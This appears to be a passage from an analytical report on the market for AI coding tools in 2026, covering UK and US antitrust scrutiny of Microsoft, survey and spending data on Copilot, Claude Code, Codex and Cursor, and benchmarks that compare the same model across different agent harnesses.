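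In June 2026 an anonymous provider of AI services (2026) told the CMA about Microsoft's position in developer tools, noting that 88.1% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used GitHub. It also cited earlier CMA findings that VS Code had 30–40% of its market in 2023 and that Microsoft had significant market power in Visual Studio. The five activities in the October proposal do not include GitHub or the editors.

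Two other pieces of CMA work are related but do not address AI coding tools. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an inquiry into whether Microsoft obscured a cheaper plan when it added Copilot to Microsoft 365 and raised the price. This inquiry also concerns the office assistant. For a separate review of cloud services, the CMA asks developers in *Business software and cloud services* (2026) about access controls and Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. Developers use both to run software rather than write it.

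In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in November 2024, according to Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024). By February 2026 it had demanded information from at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reports that the FTC is mainly concerned with whether Microsoft makes Windows and Office harder to use on competing clouds, and whether it bundles AI, security and identity software into those two products.

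Feiner (2026), in *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*, adds that the FTC asked companies about competing with sellers that combine extra features with an AI product or with software like Microsoft 365. Former FTC chair William Kovacic told Feiner that agencies usually gather this kind of information early in an investigation. As of about June, FTC staff had not recommended a lawsuit. If they did, the two commissioners would have to vote on it. The investigation's stated purpose covers Microsoft's cloud, "software products, and related services", which is broad enough to include GitHub Copilot, but neither Bloomberg nor Feiner mentions developer tools.

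Google has told the CMA that the Teams commitments are a precedent for prompt intervention, but they are a poor example of it. Between Slack's complaint and the binding commitments, Teams added well over 100 million users and Slack changed owners.

### Chat needs colleagues, but coding doesn't

A chat service is useless to someone whose colleagues aren't on it. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who might want to talk. If three people move to Slack, only three of those pairs can talk there, and the people who moved still have to check Teams for messages from the other seven. Slack could win the team only by persuading most of it to move at about the same time, while Microsoft could put Teams on all ten computers at once.

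If three of ten developers move from Copilot to Claude Code, each gets nearly the full benefit on the first day. All ten still change the same files and open the same kind of pull request, and a reviewer may not know which tool helped write the code. Teams do gain something from sharing a coding tool, such as common instructions for the agent and advice from colleagues, but much less than they gain from sharing a chat service.

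This also makes coding tools easier to compare. A company can't learn much about Slack from one employee's trial, because the trial has to include the people that employee talks to, but one developer can give the same bug to two coding agents and compare the repairs in an afternoon. A bundled tool that is clearly worse is therefore more likely to be replaced in coding than in chat, where most employees may never see the alternative at work.

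Each additional Teams user also costs Microsoft very little, whereas inference costs would make it expensive to add unlimited GitHub Copilot to every office suite in the same way.

The market for AI coding tools most resembles the contest between Teams and Slack when the employer chooses the tool. Developers at a company that allows only Copilot depend on a central purchasing decision as much as employees who preferred Slack did. But the company can approve a second coding tool for one department without disrupting the others, which is much harder to do with chat.

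## Who uses and pays for which AI coding tool?

More developers used Claude Code at work in mid-2026 than any other AI coding tool. By September, about 70% of what companies spent on such tools went to Claude Code and Codex. GitHub Copilot came second in use but received only a small share of the spending. It led in large companies at the start of the year, though the surveys that show this are about ten months old. Many of these figures come from companies that sell coding tools or own a stake in a company that does.

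### What developers use at work

JetBrains runs the broadest surveys of use. In May–July 2026, JetBrains asked more than 15,000 professional developers around the world which tools they used at work. Results from a January survey of more than 10,000 developers, along with some figures from 2025, appear in JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?*

| Tool | Use, mid-2025 | Use, January 2026 | Use, May–July 2026 | Awareness, January 2026 | Awareness, May–July 2026 |
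|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | About 3% | 18% | 39% | 57% | – |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 29% | 21% | 76% | 79% |
| Codex | – | 3% | 16% | 27% | 65% |
| Cursor | – | 18% | 12% | 69% | 75% |
| JetBrains AI or Junie | – | 11% | 9% | – | – |
| OpenCode | – | – | 7% | – | 42% |
| Google Antigravity | Not yet released | 6% | 6% | 29% | 47% |

Copilot held its share until January, then lost more than a quarter of it in about five months. More developers had heard of it by then, so the loss wasn't due to a lack of awareness. Cursor followed the same pattern. Antigravity became much better known but gained no users, which suggests that Google's promotion reached developers without persuading them to use it.

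The mid-2026 shares add up to 110% because some developers used more than one tool. Claude Code was named as the most-used tool by 31% of developers, or about four in five of its users.

Usage differs widely between countries. In the United States, 47% of developers used Claude Code. Cursor's share in China fell from 28% to 16% between the two surveys, its largest drop anywhere. In India, 15% used Antigravity, about as many as used Cursor.

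With samples this large, chance alone would shift a result by only about a percentage point. A bigger risk is that the people who answer differ from those who don't. In January, JetBrains recruited mostly through Instagram advertisements and, in China, through the website Zhihu. The advertisements didn't mention AI, so they shouldn't have attracted an unusual number of AI enthusiasts. About 16% of the responses came from JetBrains's own research panel. JetBrains set quotas by region and adjusted the results for how familiar people were with its products. The mid-2026 figures come from a different series of surveys, so a change of two or three points may mean little, but Claude Code's 21-point rise is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

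JetBrains sells competing tools, but it published results that show its own share slipping. Its interpretation deserves more suspicion than the results do. Its April article on the January survey concluded that "product excellence now outweighs ecosystem lock-in", although Copilot still led Claude Code by 29% to 18% in that survey. JetBrains also has an interest in that conclusion, because it sells software that runs other companies' agents, which is more attractive to customers who don't want to depend on one supplier.

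Claude Code also came first in a survey by Jellyfish (2026), which sells software for managing engineering teams. Copilot fell from first place, with 42%, to third in a year. But the top three tools were within nine percentage points of each other, compared with 23 in JetBrains's survey. Jellyfish's results don't show how fast Claude Code grew, because the previous year's survey didn't offer it as an answer.

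### What companies spend

The most detailed estimate of spending comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published in November, puts companies' spending on AI coding at $34.0 billion a year. Claude Code and Codex account for $24 billion of this, up from about $1 billion a year earlier. The rest of the market grew 2.9-fold to about $10 billion.

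The totals are annual rates based on the pace of spending in September 2026, not money already spent. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 US decision-makers for Menlo that month, according to 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, a report from China's National Business Daily. Menlo combined the survey with its own market analysis, according to Rojas (2026) in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*. A survey of nearly 400 buyers can't measure every seller's revenue, so the estimates of each seller's share must depend heavily on Menlo's analysis.

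Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it may know more than outsiders about Anthropic's sales, but it benefits if others think Anthropic is winning. It also reports chatbots and coding as separate markets, so it had to decide how much of each Claude subscription to count as coding.

#### How much is left for incumbents?

Menlo estimates that "AI-native" companies, those built around AI, receive 96% of the money spent on coding. That would leave 4% of $34.0 billion, or about $1.4 billion, for established software companies, which Menlo calls incumbents. Rounding alone could put the amount anywhere from $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

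Rojas attributes $10.1 billion to independent coding companies, but this must include the incumbents' $1.4 billion, because the $10.1 billion and the labs' $24.0 billion already make up the whole market. Menlo also describes the roughly $10 billion as "the rest of the coding market". Subtracting the incumbents' revenue leaves about $8.6 billion for AI-native companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI. This includes Cursor, even though SpaceX bought it in August.

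The incumbents' $1.4 billion may not cover every platform owner. Menlo treats Google as an AI lab elsewhere in its report, and may have counted Google's coding tools as AI-native.

The spending figures may also leave out AI features inside existing products. Menlo Ventures (2025) excluded them from the previous year's totals. If the 2026 report follows the same rule, it counts a Copilot seat, which has its own price, but not an assistant included with an editor or a cloud contract. However, Menlo has changed its definitions before. Its estimate of total AI spending in 2024 was $11.5 billion in the 2025 report and $8.5 billion in the 2026 one. Whatever the rule, spending figures understate the use of bundled tools because free features bring in no money.

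#### Gartner's smaller estimate

*Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum*, from the research firm Gartner, estimates a much smaller market of $9.8 billion to $11.0 billion a year as of April 2026. The estimate includes coding assistants, AI editors, terminal agents and platforms for running agents. Gartner sells advice to companies that buy software and has less at stake than Menlo in any one seller's success.

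Growth explains most of the difference. Menlo found that coding spending rose 7.7-fold in a year, or about 18.5% a month if growth was steady. At that rate, September's $34.0 billion would have been about $14.5 billion in April. That is still a third to a half more than Gartner's estimate, but Menlo also counts app builders such as Lovable, which let people create software by describing it. The two estimates are compatible if the market more than doubled between April and September.

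#### A few very large customers

Agents can work for hours on one request, so a company's bill now depends on how much work it gives them as well as on how many developers it employs. THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) describes how this has made spending grow faster than the number of paying organisations. A small number of heavy users pulled up average spending in Menlo's survey. According to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), the average company spent about 2.5 times what it had planned for AI, while the median company spent about 1.2 times.

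This concentration appears in customer transaction data from Ramp, which issues company payment cards. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 1% of businesses accounted for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in the October 2026 data. The top 1% of businesses by AI spending paid a median of $10,200 per employee per month, 625 times the $16.32 that the median business paid. These figures cover all AI spending, not just coding tools, but they show how a tool could lead in spending because a few companies use it heavily.

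Incumbents do much better outside coding. In Menlo's figures, they receive 91% of AI spending in IT departments, 88% in data science and 68% in human resources. SaaStr names ServiceNow as the winner in IT and Workday as the winner in human resources. Those departments already used the two companies' software. Microsoft had a similar position with developers, so its existing relationship with them can't have been enough by itself. These markets are also much smaller than the coding market. Companies spend $1.6 billion a year on AI for IT and $0.9 billion on AI for human resources.

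### What Microsoft has disclosed about Copilot

Microsoft doesn't publish GitHub Copilot's revenue. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said that Copilot had 50 million users and that the number of business and enterprise seats was still growing. It didn't define "user", so the 50 million could include people who tried the free version once. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) puts paid seats at 4.7 million but gives no date for the figure. On those numbers, fewer than one user in ten has a paid seat.

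The seat count allows a rough check on Menlo's estimate. At $19 a month, 4.7 million seats would bring in $1.07 billion a year, though some customers pay more and others get discounts. Microsoft announced in July that Copilot revenue had "accelerated over 60% quarter-over-quarter". If this means that revenue rose by 60%, and if the seat count dates from before the rise, Copilot alone would have reached about $1.7 billion a year. That is more than Menlo's figure for all incumbents, so Menlo may have underestimated them. But even if incumbents received twice as much as Menlo calculated, they would have only about 8% of the market.

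Microsoft gave no new user count in October, but its *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports that customers' use of credits for agent features on GitHub had more than doubled since usage-based billing began. The company also credited stronger adoption and use of GitHub Copilot for better-than-expected revenue in its Microsoft 365 business, so it evidently counts the coding tool's sales under Microsoft 365.

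*Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that daily Copilot users rose by nearly 50% over the quarter. That figure is for the office assistant, so it can't be compared with JetBrains's results for GitHub Copilot.

Copilot can gain revenue and lose market share at the same time. If its revenue had doubled in a year when the whole market grew 7.7 times, its share of spending would have fallen by about three-quarters. The number of business seats can also grow while the share of developers who use Copilot declines, because individual users may leave and some employees may not use the seats their companies still pay for.

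### What pull requests can show

Researchers can also count the work that agents do in public. Some agents sign their commits, which are saved sets of code changes, or open pull requests from their own accounts. Amplifying had counted 225.8 million of these commits and pull requests on public GitHub projects by the end of November 2026. Claude Code made 83% of them.

| Agent | Marked pull requests, latest week | All pull requests it has opened |
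|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.9 million | 4.2 million |
| Codex | 286,000 | 5.1 million |
| Cursor | 107,000 | 614,000 |
| Devin | 14,774 | 161,000 |
| GitHub Copilot | 170 | 1.9 million |
| Jules, from Google | 9 | 1.2 million |

*Amplifying's counts for public projects. The latest week is that of 23 November 2026.*

The 170 pull requests for Copilot are almost certainly a counting error. The same source counted 43,000 a week in early May, so the table shows a 99% fall within four weeks. The count for Jules fell by almost 100% over the same period, although the accompanying text still describes Jules as growing. Amplifying identifies the Copilot agent's pull requests by the agent's account or workflow on GitHub, so a change to either could have hidden them. Amplifying says that "signals break and recover". In November 2025 it lost the signal it had been using for Codex, which briefly seemed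 to disappear.

Even when the signals work, they detect some tools more reliably than others. Claude Code signs its commits by default, but completions and edits made with Copilot or Cursor in an editor usually appear under the developer's name, as does Codex's work in the terminal. The counts also leave out private projects, where most companies keep their code and where most of Copilot's business seats are used.

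The choice of unit changes the ranking too. Amplifying has recorded about 45 Claude Code commits for every pull request that Claude Code opened, compared with about two for Copilot, so counting commits makes Claude Code look much larger. Codex ranks first by the total number of pull requests that each agent has opened. The weekly figure for Claude Code is so high because it counts every pull request that carries Claude Code's mark, even those that a person opened.

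Microsoft, whose GitHub data includes private projects, reported in October that agents opened more than a third of all pull requests on GitHub. Amplifying found signs of an agent in only 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests. Agents may be more common in private projects, or the public signals may miss about half of their work. Either way, these counts are good evidence that agents have become common and that Claude Code's visible output has grown quickly, but poor evidence of Copilot's market share.

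More output isn't necessarily more useful output, either. Developers merged 91.1% of Claude Code's recent public pull requests and 67.6% of Copilot's. But in a smaller sample from more established projects, 56% of merged agent pull requests had no human reviewer, so a high merge rate may be evidence that people trust an agent but not that its code is good.

### Large companies and small ones

At the start of 2026, the leading AI coding tool depended on the size of the company. The best-known evidence is *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026*, a survey of 906 people by Orosz's newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer. At the smallest companies, 75% of respondents used Claude Code. Copilot led at the largest companies, with a share of 56% at those with more than 10,000 employees, according to COR Summit, a developer community that summarised the survey. COR Summit also reports that 42% of respondents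 at small start-ups used Cursor.

The newsletter doesn't sell a coding tool, but its readers aren't typical developers. Anyone could take the survey, which took 10 to 15 minutes, and most of the questions were optional. Respondents typically had 11 to 15 years of experience, and most lived in Europe or the United States. Each company-size group also had few respondents. If 150 respondents worked at the largest companies, chance alone could move the 56% by about eight points in either direction.

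These readers seem to have adopted Claude Code earlier than other developers. It was already the most-used tool in their survey in early 2026, when Copilot still led by a wide margin in JetBrains's broader sample. Claude Code took the lead in that sample about half a year later.

JetBrains also found that Copilot was more widely used in large companies, but the difference was smaller. In January 2026, 40% of developers at companies with more than 5,000 employees used it, compared with 29% of all developers. If a fifth of the sample worked at such companies, about 26% of the other developers would have used Copilot.

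The third source is a survey by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in OpenAI. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the answers of 100 senior executives surveyed in January. All worked for companies with revenue of at least $500 million, and more than half of the companies had over 10,000 employees. Copilot was the leading coding product. When they could, 65% of the companies preferred to buy from an incumbent, citing trust, integration with their existing systems and simpler purchasing.

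With 100 respondents, the 65% could be off by about nine percentage points. The executives came from a commercial database and were not a random sample. They may also know more about what their company bought than about what its developers use. However, a firm that invests in start-ups has little reason to exaggerate Microsoft's lead, so that result is more believable.

The survey's results for AI models should be read with more caution, because the firm behind it had invested in OpenAI. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Menlo, which had invested in Anthropic, estimated that in 2025 Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on direct access to models and OpenAI had 27%. The two firms studied different companies and defined spending differently, so both results could be accurate.

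Orosz says Copilot leads in large companies because Microsoft is good at selling to them and bundles Copilot with other products. Tessl, which sells tools for developers who use agents, also thinks distribution is a more likely explanation than technical quality. The bundling claim is doubtful, since Microsoft 365 doesn't include GitHub Copilot. Existing contracts and approvals are a better explanation, and they match the reasons a16z's executives gave.

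About 10% of The Pragmatic Engineer's respondents at companies of every size used Google's Gemini command-line tool or Antigravity. Like Microsoft, Google has cloud and office contracts with large companies, but its coding tools were no more popular there than in start-ups. So having contracts for other software wasn't enough by itself to give a coding tool the advantage Copilot had in large companies.

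Claude Code was about nine months old when the survey took place, and Orosz suspects that companies with slow procedures hadn't approved it yet. People at larger companies were less likely to feel free to experiment with tools, and Claude Code use followed nearly the same pattern. If he is right, some of Copilot's lead came from slow approvals and would shrink as more companies approved Claude Code.

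### Approved tools and tools in active use

A company may approve a tool that its developers rarely open. LeadDev, which publishes articles and runs conferences for engineering managers, asked nearly 600 people which tools organisations had adopted and which tool was most actively used. It published the results in *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?* (September 2026).

| Tool | Adopted | Most actively used |
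|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 78% | 50% |
| Claude, the model or chatbot | 64% | 18% |
| GitHub Copilot | 56% | 14% |

One in four organisations that had adopted Copilot reported it as their most active tool, compared with nearly two in three for Claude Code. LeadDev describes the right-hand column as daily use, but the answers don't support that, because an organisation that uses both tools every day can name only one as the most active. The survey shows that Copilot was often the second tool, but not that three-quarters of its seats were idle.

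Dan Moore, a director at the software company FusionAuth, told LeadDev that developers don't always prefer the tools their employer paid for. He argues that when developers use other tools instead, managers should ask what they were looking for. Only 31% of organisations in the survey measured what their AI tools achieved, so many could renew a contract without noticing that developers had stopped using the tool.

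Usage figures also include employees who don't choose for themselves. About one in eight respondents to The Pragmatic Engineer's survey used whichever AI model was their company's default, and a usage survey counts them the same as people who compared several tools and picked one.

### Why the rankings differ

The measures can give different results. Suppose a company with 1,000 developers pays $19 a month per developer for Copilot for all of them, and $150 a month per developer for Claude Code for 600 of them.

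| Measure | Copilot | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Paid seats | 1,000 | 600 |
| Developers who use it each week | 700 | 560 |
| Developers who use it most | 400 | 520 |
| Monthly spending | $19,000 | $90,000 |
| Pull requests with the tool's mark | 200 | 3,000 |

Different measures of Copilot's position at this company would give different results, all of them accurate. An executive answering a survey could call Copilot the company's most widely adopted coding tool. Its developers would name Copilot most often if asked to list every tool they used, but would name Claude Code most often if they could choose only one. Copilot would account for 17% of the company's spending and about 6% of its marked pull requests.

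Price accounts for much of the gap between use and spending. Copilot seats are cheap enough for a company to give one to everyone, including people who write code once a week. Agents that carry out long tasks cost more and attract developers who use them heavily. Copilot could therefore have 21% of developers while all incumbents together have about 4% of spending.

Spending is a better measure than usage of who can afford to develop the next product. It is a weaker measure of reach, since one company with very large AI bills can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Usage data is better for judging whether a default tool keeps people from trying something else, but a survey should separate people who chose a tool from those who were given one.

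Menlo found that 55% of the growth in AI spending came from new budgets and the rest from existing budgets for software, staff and other purposes. Claude Code may therefore take most of the new money while Copilot keeps most of its seats.

### Is Copilot still ahead in large companies?

The three surveys in which Copilot leads or is stronger in large companies all date from January or early 2026. Since then, Claude Code's share of developers has more than doubled, Codex's has grown about fivefold, and Copilot's has fallen by eight points. If Copilot's share at companies with more than 5,000 employees had fallen proportionally with its overall share, it would have dropped from 40% to about 29%. Long contracts may have slowed the decline there.

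The later evidence is mixed. By September, more of the organisations in LeadDev's survey had adopted Claude Code than Copilot, as Orosz's explanation about slow approvals would predict, but LeadDev's headline figures don't separate large organisations from small ones. Menlo's estimates put Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead in spending, but a large company can spend most of its coding-tool budget on Claude Code while more of its employees have Copilot.

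Microsoft reported growth in business and enterprise seats in July and stronger adoption in October. Copilot probably still has more seats than Claude Code in many large companies, but it is less likely to be the tool their developers use most, and it almost certainly doesn't receive most of their spending on AI coding.

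## Why did GitHub Copilot lose its lead despite its distribution?

Copilot's share of use fell in the first half of 2026, even though more developers than ever had heard of it. Many already had it in their editor but still chose Claude Code or Codex. Better models had made agents useful enough to run from a terminal, and Microsoft was slower than Anthropic to offer a terminal agent. Quality also mattered, but the quality gap is harder to find than Copilot's decline would suggest. Copilot and Claude Code fix about the same number of bugs in tests where both run the same model.

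### From hearing about a tool to using it

Dividing the share of developers who use a tool at work by the share who have heard of it gives a rough measure of how well the tool does among developers who know about it. For Copilot in mid-2026, this was 21% divided by 79%, or 27%. The table gives the same ratio for other tools, using figures from JetBrains.

| Tool | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
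| GitHub Copilot | 38% | 27% |
| Claude Code | 32% | At least 39% |
| Cursor | 26% | 16% |
| Codex | 11% | 25% |
| OpenCode | – | 17% |
| Google Antigravity | 21% | 13% |

*Users at work as a percentage of the developers who had heard of each tool.*

If Claude Code was as well known as Copilot in mid-2026, 49% of the developers who had heard of it used it. Even if every developer had heard of it, that share would be 39%, well above Copilot's.

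In January, though, Copilot was ahead on this measure as well as in total use. Claude Code had been catching up. About 10% of the developers who knew about it used it in spring 2025, 24% in September and 32% in January. Its share of use then reached 39%, which publicity alone can't explain. If the rate had stayed at 32%, Claude Code's share couldn't have passed 32% even if every developer had known about it.

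A tool's rate can fall simply because the tool suddenly becomes better known, since many of the people who have just heard of it have little interest in it. This probably explains some of Antigravity's drop. It doesn't explain Copilot's, because awareness of Copilot rose by only three points. Unusually, awareness of Codex and its rate both more than doubled in about five months.

These rates show that Copilot didn't lack reach, but they don't explain why it lost its lead. Someone may know Copilot and not use it because they tried it and disliked it, because their employer bought something else, or because they reached a usage limit. Awareness also depends partly on use, since developers often hear about a tool from colleagues who have it. Copilot has been around since 2021, so the people who know it include many who gave it up years ago. The timing of events is more useful for separating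 these causes.

### What Cursor had before Copilot did

Cursor was the first serious challenge to Copilot's product. Menlo Ventures' *2025* (2025) lists four things that Cursor offered earlier:

- answers that drew on the whole project
- edits to several files at once
- a way to approve or reject each proposed change
- commands in ordinary language

Cursor also let its users choose new models as soon as they came out. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that programmers liked, in June 2024. Cursor's users could use it immediately, but GitHub didn't add it to Copilot until that October.

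Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, whose model is part of its account, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gives a similar one. *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella* (Constantin, 2026) reports an interview in which he said that Cursor built a strong agent mode and Microsoft then matched it. GitHub previewed its own agent mode in February 2025. Nadella had little to gain by praising a competitor, so his account of who came first is believable.

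Developers seem to have thought less of Copilot after trying Cursor. Wang and colleagues report that Copilot's recommendation score among these developers fell by 48 points. The score is the percentage of people who would enthusiastically recommend a product minus the percentage who are critical of it, so the drop could mean that 24 of every 100 developers went from enthusiasts to critics, or that 48 of every 100 went from enthusiasts to neutral.

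The evidence for that enormous drop is one sentence about an earlier survey, with no sample size or starting score. The sentence refers to "Microsoft Copilot", the name of a general chatbot, although a comparison with Cursor makes sense only for GitHub Copilot. Andreessen Horowitz, which ran the survey, had invested in Cursor. Still, the drop fits Allcott and colleagues' finding that a trial of Bing changed many Google users' minds.

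Cursor's better features explain its rise more easily than Copilot's fall. In April and May 2025, Copilot was the most used AI tool in a survey by The Pragmatic Engineer, with about half of the nearly 3,000 respondents using it. Cursor was already the second most-mentioned editor, two years after its launch and with no marketing spending. In JetBrains's broader surveys, Copilot's share was 29% both that spring and the following January. Many of Cursor's users must therefore have been new to AI coding tools or have kept using Copilot as well.

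### Satisfaction and the jump in agent ability

Claude Code's users were already very happy with it by the time Copilot's share began to fall. In January 2026, JetBrains found that 91% of Claude Code users were satisfied and that the tool had a recommendation score of 54, on a scale from −100 to +100. Both figures were the highest of any tool in the survey. At about the same time, The Pragmatic Engineer asked its readers which tool they loved most, and 46% named Claude Code, 19% Cursor and 9% Copilot.

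These figures favour new tools. Most people who used Claude Code in January had chosen it within the previous few months, and anyone who disliked it could easily have stopped. Copilot's users included people whose employers gave them nothing else. A tool that companies assign to everyone will have more unenthusiastic users than one that people choose, even if the two are equally good. Also, a question about the most-loved tool allows only one answer, so a tool that many people find adequate can score poorly.

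Agents' abilities changed more sharply than any satisfaction score. Menlo Ventures considers Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the first model that could carry out complex, multi-step tasks with little supervision. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, traffic from agents tripled in the week after the launch. It overtook traffic from people in early February 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had each released another model. Menlo has also invested in OpenRouter, and OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, but it is hard to attribute a tripling in one week to anything other than the launch of Opus 4.5.

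The surveys only partly support this account. Claude Code's share had already quadrupled, from about 3% to 12%, between spring and September 2025, so Opus 4.5 didn't start its growth. That growth later sped up, from about 1.5 percentage points a month between September and January to about four a month between January and mid-2026. Copilot's decline happened entirely in that last period.

Copilot's subscribers could also use Opus 4.5, so Anthropic's better model doesn't by itself explain why developers wanted Anthropic's agent, though it does explain why they wanted agents.

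### Agents that don't need a place in the editor

Nadella's explanation is that Anthropic's model moved developers from the editor to the command-line interface (CLI). He said the model had "truly made the CLI the form factor" and that within about six months the IDE "kind of faded away". Microsoft had spent a decade making its editor the place where programmers worked, and it could not respond quickly.

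Anthropic released Claude Code on 22 May 2025. GitHub put its own terminal agent, Copilot CLI, into public preview on 25 September, according to an announcement listed in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026). During those four months, developers who wanted a terminal agent had to get it from a company other than Microsoft.

The delay didn't hurt Copilot straight away, since its share in January was the same as before Claude Code came out. Having a terminal agent didn't protect it afterwards either. By February 2026 all the main sellers offered one. *ProjDevBench* (2026), a test of agents on whole programming projects, ran Cursor, Copilot, Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini and Augment from the command line. If running in the terminal had been enough to make Claude Code popular, the other tools should have benefited as well. More likely, the early start gave Anthropic and OpenAI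 the first chance to show developers what a terminal agent could do, and this became valuable when the models improved.

Most developers still use an editor. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that, on average, agents wrote about 47% of the code developers produced for work in a month, while developers wrote 38% with some help from AI and 27% by hand. (The figures add up to more than 100% because people chose from ranges.) Only 22% of developers got more than four-fifths of their code from agents. The rest still wrote a good deal of code themselves, presumably in an editor.

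Heavy use of agents doesn't require a terminal. Developers who mainly used Cursor, an editor, got 58% of their code from agents on average, a similar share to those who mainly used Claude Code. The figures were highest for developers who mainly used Codex, 42% of whom got over four-fifths of their code from agents, compared with 32% for Claude Code.

VS Code lost much of its influence over which AI tool its users adopted. When a VS Code user runs another company's agent in the terminal, Microsoft keeps the user, but because the editor is free, it earns nothing from that developer's AI work unless the agent runs through a Copilot subscription.

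This loss is probably smallest among C and C++ programmers, who still wrote 38% of their code by hand, more than users of the other languages JetBrains compared. They would also lose Microsoft's C/C++ extension if they moved to Cursor. Microsoft's editor therefore seems to retain the most influence over the developers who have handed the least work to agents.

### Adding a second tool

Developers could try Claude Code without giving up Copilot, and anyone with a credit card could get a subscription.

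AI tools spread through individual users far more than older business software did. Menlo estimated in 2025 that 27% of companies' spending on AI applications began with individual users rather than a central purchase, compared with 7% for ordinary software. Counting employees who paid with their own cards might bring the AI figure close to 40%. Cursor reached $200 million in revenue before it hired anyone to sell to large companies. A seller like this may already have dozens of users at a company before it meets the purchasing department.

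Preferences could change quickly at the companies Orosz interviewed. At the logistics start-up with five engineers, the team was split evenly between Cursor and Claude Code in the summer of 2025, but almost everyone had moved to Claude Code six months later. A monitoring software company with 60 engineers tried several tools and regularly paid for larger Claude subscriptions as use grew, while other tools "mostly sit idle". Product managers there used Claude Code more than the typical engineer did, and fixed small customer complaints with it themselves. They would have been much less likely to use an AI tool inside a code editor.

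Surveys differ on how many developers use several AI tools. According to the newsletter writer rikngeek, 70% of respondents to The Pragmatic Engineer's 2026 survey used two to four AI tools at once. Developers in JetBrains's sample used, on average, only slightly more than one of the main coding tools. JetBrains's figure is the better guide to what most programmers do at work, because The Pragmatic Engineer's readers adopt new tools early and its question covered AI tools in general.

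The use of two tools can't by itself explain Copilot's lost share, because a developer who adds Claude Code and keeps using Copilot still counts as a Copilot user. Copilot's share fell by eight points, so some people must have stopped using it, even if they still had a seat. Easy trials let them compare Copilot with other tools, and something about the comparison led them to stop using Copilot even though it was often free to them.

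### The same model in different tools

Copilot's subscribers could also choose Anthropic's models, so Claude Code's advantage may have been a better harness, the software around the model. Researchers can test this by running the same model in different harnesses.

*BC-Bench* (2026) compares Copilot and Claude Code most directly, using bug-fixing tasks in a specialised language for business software. With Claude Opus 4.5, Copilot fixed 58.4% of the bugs and Claude Code fixed 57.4%. With Opus 4.6, Claude Code led by 68.5% to 65.1%. If the two tools were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about 7.5% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a small advantage for Claude Code. Switching Copilot from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 made a larger and more certain difference of 5.3 points.

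The most careful experiment is in Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), though it didn't include Copilot. They ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) on bugs from real open-source projects. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, because an agent can fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness.

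Mini-SWE-agent is a useful comparison because it is so basic. It gives the model only a command line and does nothing to manage long conversations. If Claude Code succeeded because of its engineering, it should beat mini-SWE-agent easily.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested the related belief that a lab's own harness gets more out of the lab's model. It ran the same 80 tasks in the lab's harness and in a neutral one called deepagents.

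| Test | Model | Lab's own harness | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BC-Bench*, bug fixing | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code 57.4% | Copilot 58.4% |
| *BC-Bench*, bug fixing | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code 68.5% | Copilot 65.1% |
| Liu and Han, 45 hard tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code 36 or 37 tasks | Mini-SWE-agent 37, OpenCode 38 |
| Liu and Han, 391 other tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code 95.1% | Mini-SWE-agent 93.1%, OpenCode 93.4% |
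| Arjmandi, 80 tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's software 48.8% | Deepagents 50.0% |
| Arjmandi, 80 tasks | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's software 55.6% | Deepagents 54.4% |

Claude Code may be two or three points better with some of Anthropic's models, but most developers wouldn't notice a gap that small. The harness can matter much more for particular models. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode trailed by eight or nine points with one model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 with another. *ANCHOR* (2026) found that on one of its measures a small OpenAI model scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, while a Chinese model did about ten points better in Cline. These gaps are mismatches between a model and a harness, and no seller consistently benefits from them.

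In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that success rates differed by up to eight percentage points, while the amount of text the model processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Developers would notice the extra processing as slow answers or a monthly allowance that runs out early.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a Microsoft paper, studied the company's engineers during an early-2026 rollout of Claude Code and Copilot CLI. Engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in their own weeks without either tool, and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. Some engineers moved from Claude Code to Copilot CLI after a workshop.

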